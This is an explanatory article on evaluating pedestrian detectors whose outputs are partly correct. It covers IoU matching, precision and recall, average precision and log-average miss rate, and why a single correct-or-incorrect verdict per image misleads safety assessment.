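# How to evaluate perception systems whose outputs are partly correct

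## What does a pedestrian detector report, and how can the report be partly right?

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding people in sensor data, usually images from a camera on a vehicle. It is part of object detection, the branch of computer vision that identifies and locates objects in a scene. Emergency braking systems and automated vehicles depend on it. The detector passes a list of people and their positions to the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and the planner brakes for the people on the list or steers around them. Most detectors today are deep neural networks trained on images in which human annotators have drawn a rectangle around each object.

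Engineers evaluate a pedestrian detector by running it on images whose contents they know and comparing its output with those contents. The output can be partly right, as when the detector finds four of the five people in a street. A spam filter, by contrast, gives one answer per message, and each answer is right or wrong. Whether the detector's output is safe depends on which person it missed, for how long, and what the vehicle then does.

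### From the sensor to a list of boxes

A pedestrian detector normally takes a single camera frame as input. Some systems instead use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in three dimensions. The detector outputs a list, which can be empty. According to Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, each entry has three parts: a bounding box (a rectangle, or a cuboid in 3D, that marks where the object is), a class such as pedestrian, car or truck, and a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1.

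Many networks first propose a large number of overlapping boxes for the same person, and software then thins them out in two steps. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. The confidence threshold then removes every box whose score is too low. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, write the final list as

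D(c) = { R ∈ D : p(R) > c }

where D is the set of boxes left after suppression, p(R) is the score of box R and c is the threshold. Researchers often set c very low in benchmark tests (Feifel and colleagues used 0.01) so that they can study the detector over a whole range of thresholds. A vehicle on the road runs at one value, and its planner never receives the boxes below it. For this reason Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, tie any safety claim to the detector at its particular threshold.

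### Counting what the detector found

The evaluator compares the list with the ground truth, the human-made labels that say which people are in an image and where. A predicted box almost never coincides with the labelled one to the pixel, so the comparison needs a measure of overlap. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU). For a predicted box B and a labelled box G,

IoU = area(B ∩ G) / area(B ∪ G)

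which is 0 if the boxes do not touch and 1 if they coincide. Take a predicted box of exactly the right size that sits too far to one side. If the box is w wide and the sideways error is s, the IoU is (w − s)/(w + s), and it drops to 0.5 once s reaches a third of w. People are narrow, so that is a small error: 20 cm for a box 60 cm wide. IoU is more forgiving about size. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a box 41% too large in both dimensions, which scores the same 0.5 as a box of the right size displaced by only 18% in each. They also cite a finding that people have trouble learning to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.7 by eye.

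The next step is to match boxes with labelled people. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), which presents a toolbox for sorting detection errors, describes the usual rule. A box matches a labelled object if both have the same class and their IoU exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. Each labelled object can have at most one match, and if several boxes qualify, the match is the one with the greatest overlap.

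Three counts follow. A matched box is a true positive (TP). A box without a match is a false positive (FP), or phantom detection. The second name is slightly unfair, because the count includes duplicate boxes and badly placed boxes on people who really are there. A labelled person without a match is a false negative (FN), or missed person. From these counts come the two basic scores:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

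recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a labelled person, and recall is the share of labelled people the detector found. The miss rate is one minus recall.

Precision and recall both change with the confidence threshold. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* (Padilla, Netto and da Silva) works through an example with 24 boxes and 15 labelled objects, where a box matches an object if their IoU is at least 0.3. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, three boxes remain and two are correct, so precision is 0.67 and recall is 0.13. At 0.46, fourteen remain and six are correct, so precision falls to 0.43 and recall rises to 0.40. With no threshold, precision is 0.29 and recall is 0.47. Even then, eight of the 15 objects are unmatched. Average precision, the field's usual summary score, condenses this trade-off into one number.

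Evaluations of medical tests and spam filters also use a fourth count, true negatives, which are correct "no" answers, such as a healthy patient whom the test clears. In detection, a true negative would be any rectangle that contains no person and that the detector left off its list. Padilla and colleagues treat the number of such rectangles as infinite and drop the count. Even if edges must fall on pixel boundaries, an image of 1024 by 2048 pixels contains about 1.1 trillion rectangles. A detector that reported nothing in a street full of people would be right about nearly all of them, so its accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, would be close to 100%. The false positive rate is equally useless because it also depends on true negatives.

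All of these counts depend on correct labels, and the labels are often wrong. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel four widely used datasets. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes, expert reviewers found that the original labels missed 41.5% of all visible objects, but this overstates the problem because it includes regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately excluded from evaluation. Among objects at least 40 pixels high whose class annotators largely agreed on, missing labels came to 2.4% of the original number of labels and misaligned boxes to another 5.5%. For pedestrians alone, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) puts missing and inaccurate KITTI annotations together at 18% or more. When a detector finds an unlabelled person, the detection counts as a false positive. The new labels hardly changed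 the ranking of detectors, but they did change the absolute scores, and a safety requirement such as "at least 99% of pedestrians" depends on those scores.

### How an output can be partly right

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, detection is more complicated than yes-or-no classification in two ways. A detector makes several predictions on one image by design, and each prediction can be partly correct, depending on how closely its location matches the object's.

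Because of the first complication, a detector can find some people in an image and miss others. Suppose a parked car hides the legs of a man stepping into the road, while a woman stands in full view on the pavement. A detector may well report only her. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pose and occlusion, measured how much more often detectors miss people with hidden body parts. The gap averaged 21.1% for ankles, knees and hips, 12.2% for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7% for eyes, ears and nose. Detectors also missed people more often when they stood with their legs together, as people do while waiting at a crossing. So the people a detector misses are not a random sample of those present, and a recall of 0.8 does not mean that everyone in the scene had the same 80% chance of being detected.

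The second complication causes position errors. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026), a study of roadside lidar, describes a detector that placed its boxes on the right targets, but with centres too far off for such small objects, so their IoU fell below the threshold and they were scored as false positives. Each such box can count as two errors, a false positive and a missed person, unless another box matches that person. The remedy was to move the centre of each pedestrian box to the middle of the laser points inside it. (This would not work for cars, because the scanner receives points only from the sides that face it.) Such errors are common, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite an older analysis in which they made up most of the false detections of people. Feifel and colleagues argue that false positives around real pedestrians disrupt an automated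 vehicle less than "ghost detections", boxes with no one near them, yet both lower precision equally. Fraunhofer notes that how exact a position must be depends on what the rest of the system does with it.

Non-maximum suppression can also reduce two people to one box, because it cannot distinguish two boxes on one person from two boxes on two people who stand close together. *NMS by Representative Region* (Huang, Ge and colleagues, 2020) reports that in camera images a low overlap limit deletes people who stand partly behind others, while a high one lets through many duplicates. The lidar study had the same problem with a limit of 0.3 and pedestrian boxes 0.7 m across. Raising the limit for pedestrians to 0.7 increased the detector's overall mean average precision (the average precision over all classes, from 0 to 1) from 0.0751 to 0.4295, and switching suppression off lowered it to 0.0376.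 The study attributes the losses to neighbours less than a metre apart. Geometry suggests they were closer than that, since two accurately placed square boxes of that size, side by side, overlap by more than 0.3 only if their centres are within about 38 cm. The people missed were presumably standing shoulder to shoulder, or had boxes that were already off-centre. A merged pair is counted as one true positive and one missed person, although the vehicle has a box roughly where both people stand.

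A box can be in the right place with the wrong class. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) obtained 48 valid tracks of road users, of which the software classified 47 correctly. The exception was a cyclist riding straight at the scanner. From the front a bicycle is about as wide as a person, and the software labelled the rider a pedestrian. Under the usual matching rule, this counts as both a false pedestrian detection and a missed cyclist. If the evaluator put pedestrians and cyclists in a single class, the same box would count as correct. The error can still matter on the road, because a planner that assumes walking pace will predict the wrong position for the rider a second later. Wheelchair users are also difficult to classify, and *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of camera systems for protecting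 people outside cars, lists confusion with small vehicles and static obstacles.

The last case needs video. A detector that works on single images processes each frame separately, so a person it has found can disappear from its output and then reappear. *Albireo* (2026), a system for video detection on small computers, calls this "detector flicker". *Moving Like a Human* (2026) measured it on a 57-second clip, filmed with a hand-held camera, of one person walking through scrubland. YOLOv8n, a small and popular detector, reported a detection in 72% of the frames and left 88 gaps totalling 15.7 seconds. The average gap was about 0.18 seconds, but three lasted longer than a second. A vehicle at 10 m/s would travel 1.8 m during the average gap and more than 10 m during each of those three. The rates are weak evidence about detectors on cars, because the clip was not filmed from a vehicle, the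 person was mostly small and distant, and the developers of a competing system made the measurement. The pattern of many short gaps and a few long ones matters more here than the 72% detection rate.

Vehicles reduce flicker with a tracker, software that links detections of the same person across frames and can carry a position through a short gap. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a vehicle therefore need not detect a person in every frame. But trackers can also lengthen a gap. *Albireo* describes one design that discards a known object after a single missed frame and reports it again only after several new detections, so one missed frame becomes a gap of several. In *Albireo*'s pilot tests, keeping the old position for five or eight frames lowered accuracy because outdated boxes stayed on the list.

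### What a confidence score of 50% means

One might hope that the confidence score takes care of partial correctness, with a high score for a solid detection and a low one for a doubtful one. The difficulty is that the score mixes two kinds of doubt. In detectors of the YOLO family, Bloomfield and colleagues explain, training pushes the score towards a product:

confidence = P(the box contains an object) × IoU with the true box

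A score of 0.5 can then mean either that there is an even chance of a person here, with an exact box if there is one, or that there is certainly a person here but the box fits poorly. The difference matters for planning because the road may be clear in the first case, while in the second it is not and the vehicle needs to leave more room. The score alone is not enough to tell which case applies, and in practice it is usually a blend of the two.

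The threshold makes this worse because, with c at 0.6, the detector discards both boxes, including the one on a person whose presence was not in doubt.

Not all detectors define the score this way. Fraunhofer describes it as the likelihood that the class is correct. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), an aviation study, multiplies the probability that the box contains any object by the probability of the class, which leaves out position. Even so, *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) found that boxes with low confidence also tend to have low IoU. The link is loose, though, and *Pixel-level Quality Assessment for Oriented Object Detection* (2025) describes the mismatch between class scores and true box quality as a known weakness of detectors. Some designs add a separate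 output that estimates the IoU, which would be what a planner needs, but they then combine it with the class score to rank the boxes, so one number again mixes uncertainty about class and position.

Another limit is that even reliable scores describe only the boxes the detector reports. A missed person has no box and therefore no score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out.

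### The crossing scene

We can use a small invented scene to compare evaluation methods on the same facts. A vehicle drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards five pedestrians, P1 to P5. Two detectors, X and Y, process the same camera frame. Neither reports a pedestrian who isn't there, and every box they report fits its person well.

| Person | Position | Time until the vehicle gets there | Detector X | Detector Y |
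|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | in the vehicle's lane, 12 m ahead | 1.2 s | missed | found |
| P2 | at the kerb, 25 m ahead | 2.5 s | found | found |
| P3, P4, P5 | on the far pavement, beyond 40 m | more than 4 s | found | missed |

X finds four of the five people, so its recall is 4/5 = 0.8. Y finds two, so its recall is 2/5 = 0.4. Every box either detector reports matches a person, so both have a precision of 1.

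X misses only P1, the person in the vehicle's lane. Y misses three people on the far pavement, who are outside the vehicle's path but could step off the kerb in the next few seconds. The frame does not show whether X detected P1 a tenth of a second earlier, or whether Y is about to detect the other three as the vehicle gets closer. It also does not show how hard the vehicle can brake or what its planner does when the lane ahead appears empty. Without this information, we cannot tell from the recall figures which detector is safer.

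## Why does a single verdict of correct or incorrect fail?

The practice of giving every output one verdict comes from reliability engineering, where it works well. For example, a safety system may have the sole job of shutting down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Engineers call each such rise in pressure a demand, and on each demand the system either shuts the plant down or fails to. Its probability of failure on demand is the long-run share of demands on which it fails. An engineer can estimate this by dividing the number of failures by the number of demands, then use the result in the risk calculation for the whole plant.

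### From demands to images

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, adapted the measure to classifiers, which assign a label to each input. An input takes the place of a demand and a wrong label takes the place of a failure. They call the result the probability of misclassification per input:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

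where I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Op(x) is the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is to turn up in use. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, an aviation study, gives the same definition for any learned model f with discrete inputs:

Pr(f(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr_X(x)

Here y is the correct response to x, and Pr_X(x) is the probability that x occurs. The indicator function 1_f(x) is 1 when f(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all possible inputs. If the only possible inputs are three images, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model gets only the last one wrong, its failure probability is 0.1. Pai proves that for a model with two possible answers, the failure probability equals the generalisation error under zero-one loss, machine learning theory's measure of the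 rate of mistakes on new data.

The first of the definition's two assumptions concerns the inputs. A trained network is deterministic, so it always gets a particular image right or always gets it wrong, and the only randomness is in which image comes next. The failure probability λ therefore describes a model in a particular place of use, and it can change when the place does. Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary test accuracy estimates 1 − λ only if the test images represent the operational profile. They add that the images may not, because developers normally balance their data across categories.

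The other assumption is independence. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) interprets λ as the share of failures in an infinite sequence of independently selected inputs. Each input is then like the toss of a biased coin, and the number of failures in n inputs follows a binomial distribution.

A recent version of the approach is Bayesian. In Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, an assessor starts with a belief about a yes-or-no classifier, such as 90% confidence that it meets its accuracy target, and updates the belief from counts of correct and wrong classifications. One of their examples has 50,000 classifications with two false positives and two false negatives. If P and Q are the unknown probabilities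 of the two errors, the likelihood of that record is

P² · Q² · (1 − P − Q)^49,996

and Bayes' rule combines it with the prior belief. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, so the method takes the least favourable one that fits what they can justify.

### The argument against one verdict per image

The case against using this measure for a pedestrian detector has four premises.

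1. To estimate a failure probability, the evaluator needs a rule that sorts every output into successes and failures.
2. A classifier comes with such a rule, since its label either equals the true label or doesn't. For a detector, someone has to invent one.
3. After the sorting, all outputs with the same verdict count alike.
4. Whichever rule the evaluator picks, some outputs with the same verdict differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

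If all four hold, a system can have a low failure probability even though dangerous failures are common, or a high one even though nearly all its failures are harmless.

The first and third premises follow from the definition. The second is true because predicted boxes are almost never exact, so f(x) ≠ y is literally true for nearly every image with a person in it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure needs a new definition for tasks such as traffic sign detection. Their estimation method also depends on dividing the inputs into small cells in which every input has the same correct label. Street scenes have no such cells if the label includes a box, because the correct box moves whenever the person does. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes the more general point that it is unclear how an engineer would formally specify that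 an image contains a car.

Pai gives a rule for a system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxies. An image counts as a hit if the detector reports the sign with the correct box and class, and as a miss otherwise. This is workable because Pai considers one kind of sign and assumes that the scene contains nothing a detector could mistake for it. The same rule does not suit a street with five people in it.

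The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and a mild form of the problem already exists for classifiers. Zhao and colleagues note that labelling a red traffic light green is a safety-critical error, while other errors only reduce performance, but they count both together for brevity. Dong and colleagues say that only safety-related errors should be included in the calculation.

Salako and Muhammad calculated what can go wrong when a record omits the type of error. They consider a safety monitor that makes about 9 × 10¹¹ classifications without a failure and then fails once. It must then make more correct classifications before the assessor is again 95% confident in the original accuracy claim. If the record shows only that a failure occurred, the monitor needs around 10¹⁰ more. If the record shows whether the failure was a false positive or a false negative, it needs about 10¹³ more.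 If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor is incapable of one of the two errors, no number is enough, because that error may be the one that occurred.

These are worst cases over all the priors an assessor could defend, with targets chosen for illustration, so the factor of a thousand doesn't transfer to a real vehicle. Leaving out the type of failure makes no difference when no failures are on record, but when there are some, it can make the conclusion too optimistic, even for an assessor who is trying to be cautious. This happens even with only two types of error, whereas a pedestrian detector can miss any combination of the people in view. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their analysis also leaves out near misses and degrees of severity.

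### Rules that count people

The strictest rule counts an image as correct only if the detector finds every person in it. If the detector finds each person with probability r, independently of the others, an image with n people is correct with probability rⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows. The table shows this probability for a recall of 95% (r = 0.95), along with the two extreme ways the same number of misses could be distributed across images.

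| People in each image | Correct images, misses independent | Correct images, misses concentrated in as few images as possible | Correct images, misses spread over as many images as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 50% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% | 0% |

Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians, its misses are independent, and an image counts as correct only if the detector finds every pedestrian in it. If its vehicle moves from streets with one pedestrian in view to streets with ten, the probability that an image is incorrect rises from 5% to 40%, although the detector is as likely to find each pedestrian as before. To get 95% of images correct with 20 pedestrians in each, the detector would need a recall of about 99.7%.

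The bottom row shows a second problem. One detector finds nobody in one image out of twenty and everybody in the rest. Another misses exactly one person in every image. If every image contains twenty people, both have a recall of 95%, but the first scores 95% under the all-or-nothing rule and the second scores zero. The score also doesn't depend on whether the failed images are consecutive video frames. Missing everyone for a single frame may do little harm if a tracker bridges the gap, but missing everyone for two seconds may do a great deal.

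In the crossing scene, X and Y both fail, since X misses one person and Y misses three. The rule gives no credit for partial improvement either. If Y's developers got it to find two of the three people on the far pavement, it would still fail.

A more lenient rule might accept an image if the detector found most of the people in it. X then passes with four out of five and Y fails with two, even though the person X missed is the one in the vehicle's lane. Changing the pass mark can't make Y pass and X fail, because X found more people than Y.

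### Treating each person as a trial

The evaluator could treat each labelled person, rather than each image, as a trial, which the detector passes by finding that person. Recall works this way, which removes the direct dependence on crowd size and preserves the difference between missing one person and missing three.

Misses cluster within an image, so the people in it can't be treated as independent trials. They share the same glare, rain, darkness and motion blur, and one parked van can hide several of them. When people stand close together, non-maximum suppression can also discard correct detections as duplicates.

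Clustering need not bias the recall figure, but it makes it less certain. Suppose a test contains 100 images of ten people each, and the detector finds 950 of the 1,000. If the misses were independent, the standard error would be √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1000), or about 0.7 percentage points. If people in the same image were always found or missed together, the test would really contain only 100 trials, and the standard error would be 2.2 points. In general, the variance grows by a factor of

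1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people per image and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for two people in the same image. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 1,000 people provide about as much evidence as 357 independent ones would.

Video makes the problem worse, because consecutive frames show the same people in almost the same light and so are not independent. Pai models twelve successive images of a sign as independent trials, while acknowledging that they are not. Pai uses the model only to set a requirement, the tolerable miss rate per image, and engineers must then test the detector on realistic, dependent images. This is reasonable, but the binomial formula cannot then also show that a detector meets the requirement.

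Salako and Muhammad examined how doubts about independence affect the confidence gained from a long run without failures. An assessor who is certain of independence becomes more confident with every success. If the assessor has some doubt, worst-case confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy. For example, a million correct frames from an empty motorway on a dry day are poor evidence about a wet shopping street.

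### Which unit to average over

Even when two evaluators agree on which people the detector found, they can report different results. Suppose a test has two images. The first shows one person, whom the detector misses, and the second shows nine people, all of whom it finds. Pooled recall divides all the people found by all the people present:

(0 + 9) / (1 + 9) = 90%

Mean recall per image works out the recall of each image and then takes the average:

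(0/1 + 9/9) / 2 = 50%

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Pooled recall is the chance that the detector found a person picked at random from everyone in the test. Mean recall per image is the expected share of people it finds in an image picked at random. Pooling gives most of the weight to crowds, so a detector that regularly misses people walking alone on dark roads can still score well. Averaging by image gives a lone pedestrian as much weight as nine people at a crossing combined. It also requires a decision about images with nobody in them, where recall is 0/0. If most images are empty, leaving them out can produce a very different average from counting them as perfect.

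Safety targets need a unit for the same reason. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, who chaired the study committee, contrasts the 95 or 97% performance that may satisfy machine learning researchers with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that engineers would like in safety-critical systems. He gives no unit for either figure. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so one failure per billion images is 36,000 times as frequent as one failure per billion hours. Neither is a rate per person encountered, which is closer to what a pedestrian would want to know.

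### A gate trained on all-or-nothing labels

The all-or-nothing rule is in current use. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside a detector and predicts whether it has missed anyone. The paper labels an image unsafe if at least one person in it has no matching box with an IoU of 0.5 or more, and safe otherwise. The monitor accepts images that it predicts to be safe and rejects the others so that the vehicle or a human operator can respond, but it doesn't add or correct boxes.

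The monitor makes its prediction by comparing two descriptions of the image. One comes mainly from the internal activations of the detector, YOLOv8l, and the other from DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabelled images. The monitor converts each description into a vector of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two vectors. During training, it learns to make the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones.

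Zimmermann and colleagues trained it on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and tested it on 2,693 others containing 10,777 labelled people. They set the threshold on separate images so that the gate would wrongly reject 5% of the safe ones. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the test images and 84.5% of those in the images the gate accepted. Methods that only flag unfamiliar images hardly helped when they used the detector's own features (65.1 to 65.5%), which makes sense because a detector can miss people in ordinary photographs.

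The main safety measure in the study is thus recall per person, although the label is per image. Zimmermann and colleagues report both person recall and image-level scores because they measure different things. Image-level scores measure how well the gate separates safe images from unsafe ones. One of them, the AUROC, was 92.9%. This is the probability that the gate ranks a randomly chosen safe image above a randomly chosen unsafe one. Person recall is the share of people the detector finds in the images the gate accepts. A perfect gate would bring it to 100%, since it would accept only images in which the detector had found everyone. Person recall was 84.5%, so the detector missed almost one person in six in the accepted images.

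The two units also diverge when the image style changes. The study tested the gate on six other image styles, with the same threshold and no retraining.

| Type of image | Person recall without the gate | Person recall on accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% |
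| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Average of the six changed styles | 29.1% | 34.2% |

Although the AUROC still averaged 80.3% across the six styles, the detector found only 34.2% of the people in the images that the gate accepted. The paper concludes that person recall is about 85% on both familiar and new kinds of image, but its own results contradict this for the new ones. Bad weather is the relevant test for vehicles because they don't need to recognize people in tattoos. In that test, the gate reduced the share of people missed from 33.9% to 28.6%, a much smaller gain than on ordinary photographs.

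Evaluators also have to consider recall on accepted images alongside the share of images rejected, because a gate can raise recall by rejecting more images. With all-or-nothing labels, this is especially a problem in crowds. If a detector has 95% recall and its misses are independent, a perfect gate would reject 5% of images with one person and 64% of images with twenty. A vehicle that slowed down or called for help at every rejection would be close to useless in a busy city centre, even if most of the people its detector missed were far from its path. Zimmermann and colleagues concede that the label "may be too coarse for some applications" and suggest predicting the number of missed people or their location instead.

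### Where a binary verdict belongs

There are good arguments for binary verdicts. A vehicle either hits someone or doesn't, a gate must accept or reject an image, and a regulator must eventually approve or refuse a vehicle. Fault trees, the diagrams safety engineers use to trace how component failures combine, also treat each event as either happening or not. Zimmermann and colleagues add that their monitor is trained on a concrete event, a missed person, rather than on a continuous error score that stands in for it.

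A binary verdict fits the monitor in Salako and Muhammad, which checks the vehicle's planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. Intervening is correct if the plan would violate a safety condition that the engineers fixed beforehand, and allowing is correct otherwise. The two possible errors are therefore allowing a plan that would violate the condition and intervening when the plan would not.

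Judging whether a monitor's yes-or-no decision to intervene was right requires a log of non-binary measurements, including the vehicle's speed, the distance to nearby objects and how fast the gap is closing. If the monitor intervened and nothing happened, the intervention may still have been unnecessary, so analysts must reconstruct what would have happened without it, sometimes including how other road users would have reacted.

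An evaluator could do the same for a pedestrian detector by counting an output as a failure only if the detector missed someone in the vehicle's lane whom the vehicle would reach within two seconds. Under this rule X fails and Y passes, a result that no rule based on counting people could produce. The rule is a counterexample to the broadest reading of the fourth premise, that every binary rule must treat X's error and Y's alike. But it is crude. Missing a person 2.1 seconds away does not count as a failure, and a miss that lasts one frame counts as much as one that lasts until impact. The National Academies recommend much lower error rates in scenarios where errors cause more severe harm, which calls for weighting errors or setting several separate limits.

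The evaluator needs to know which person the detector missed and where that person was, even to apply the two-second rule. If the test record contains this for every frame, the evaluator can change the cutoff from two seconds to three and rescore the same test, but if it contains only "image failed", they have to go back to the images.

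## How do the standard detection scores treat a partly right output?

Object detection benchmarks give partial credit. The most common score is average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall at every confidence threshold into one number between 0 and 1. A detector can miss some objects in an image and still get a respectable AP.

### Average precision, step by step

Suppose a test contains five labelled people and a detector reports six boxes. The evaluator first matches boxes with people. When several boxes qualify for the same person, *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that picks the one with the highest confidence rather than the one with the greatest overlap. The evaluator then sorts the boxes by confidence and goes down the list, recalculating precision and recall after each box.

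| Box | Confidence | Matches a person? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.30 | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Each row uses a lower confidence threshold than the row above. Recall never decreases as the threshold falls, while precision moves up and down. The detector never finds the fifth person, so recall stops at 0.8.

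Plotting precision p against recall r gives the precision-recall curve. Evaluators usually remove the dips by replacing the precision at each recall with the best precision at that recall or any higher one, and AP is the area under the result:

p̂(r) = max p(r′) over all r′ ≥ r

AP = ∫ p̂(r) dr, from r = 0 to r = 1

In the example, p̂ is 1 up to a recall of 0.4, then 0.75 up to 0.6, then 0.67 up to 0.8, and zero after that. So

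AP = 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68

The COCO benchmark approximates the area by averaging p̂ at 101 evenly spaced recall values, which gives 0.69 here. Oksuz and colleagues found that this choice can matter much more than it does in this example. They also warn against using AP for classes with few examples, because the curve then has few points and the interpolation must cover wide gaps between them.

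When there are several classes, the evaluator calculates AP for each and takes the mean, called mean average precision (mAP). COCO also averages over ten IoU thresholds τ, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. With K classes,

mAP = (1 / 10K) · Σ_k Σ_τ AP(k, τ)

Stricter IoU thresholds lower the score. Bloomfield and colleagues reported in early 2021 that the best detector on COCO scored 0.766 at an IoU of 0.5 and 0.588 over all ten thresholds. "Person" is one of COCO's 80 classes, so performance on people makes up an eightieth of the final score.

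### What average precision keeps and loses

In the crossing scene, each detector reports a fixed list of boxes, and we don't know about any below its threshold. The precision-recall curve is therefore a single step, and AP equals precision times recall. X scores 0.8 and Y scores 0.4. Both get credit for the people they found, which they didn't under the all-or-nothing rule. But P1, who is standing in the vehicle's lane, counts for 0.2, the same as each person on the far pavement.

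The credit is also only partial at the level of the whole list. For a single box, the IoU threshold brings back the binary verdict: a box with an IoU of 0.51 counts in full, while one with 0.49 counts as a phantom and leaves its person missed. Averaging over ten thresholds replaces one large step with ten smaller ones. A box with an IoU of 0.72, for example, matches at five of the ten. (Whether IoU is the right measure of fit at all is a separate question.)

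The area under the curve also covers thresholds that the deployed system never uses. If the vehicle in the example runs at a threshold of 0.5, its planner receives the first four boxes, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6. If the developers changed the network so that box 6 disappeared, AP would fall from 0.68 to 0.55, but the vehicle would drive exactly as before. If they instead added fifty boxes with scores below 0.3, and one of them matched the fifth person, AP would rise even though the other 49 were false positives.

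Oksuz and colleagues point out that deleting low-scoring boxes never improves AP, so AP doesn't help in choosing a threshold. Because Bloomfield and colleagues tie safety claims to one threshold, they consider precision and recall at that threshold more relevant than AP.

Outputs with different kinds of errors can also have the same AP. Oksuz and colleagues constructed three examples for one image. The first finds every object, but half of its boxes match no object. The second has no false boxes but misses half of the objects. The third places its boxes less accurately. On a road, the first kind of error would make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, while the second could let it drive into someone.

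COCO has a companion score, average recall, which allows the detector a fixed number of boxes per image and averages its recall over the IoU thresholds. Bloomfield and colleagues think it may suit autonomous systems better, because missing an object usually has worse consequences than detecting one that isn't there. The best average recall on COCO at the time was only 0.69, even with 100 boxes per image. They add that both averages are meant for comparing algorithms and are fairly uninformative about how well one configuration performs.

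### The log-average miss rate

Researchers who work on pedestrian detection generally use a different summary, the log-average miss rate (LAMR). It plots the miss rate against the number of false positives per image, instead of precision against recall. The evaluator reads the miss rate off this curve at nine points, from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale (0.01, 0.018, 0.032 and so on), and takes the geometric mean:

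LAMR = exp( (1/9) · Σ_f ln MR(c_f) )

Here f runs over the nine points, and MR(c) is the miss rate at confidence threshold c. The threshold c_f brings the number of false positives per image as close as possible to f without exceeding it. Lower scores are better.

Because the LAMR is a geometric mean, it measures improvement in relative terms. Halving the miss rate at one of the nine points cuts the LAMR by about 7%, whether the drop is from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. But a miss rate of zero at any one point would make the score zero, however bad the other eight were, so evaluators have to substitute a small positive number.

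LAMR excludes the far end of the curve, where a detector reports boxes almost everywhere, but it still covers a wide range, from 0.01 to 1 false positives per image. For a camera that takes ten images a second, that is one false positive every ten seconds at the lower end and ten every second at the upper end. A tracker would remove some of these, but a vehicle could still hardly drive at the upper end, which LAMR weights as heavily as the lower end.

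The score also depends on which people the evaluator counts. The usual test is the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car. This subset includes only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and have at least 65% of their box visible. Missing anyone else doesn't affect a detector's score. Feifel and colleagues show an example in which the person left out is standing directly in front of the vehicle.

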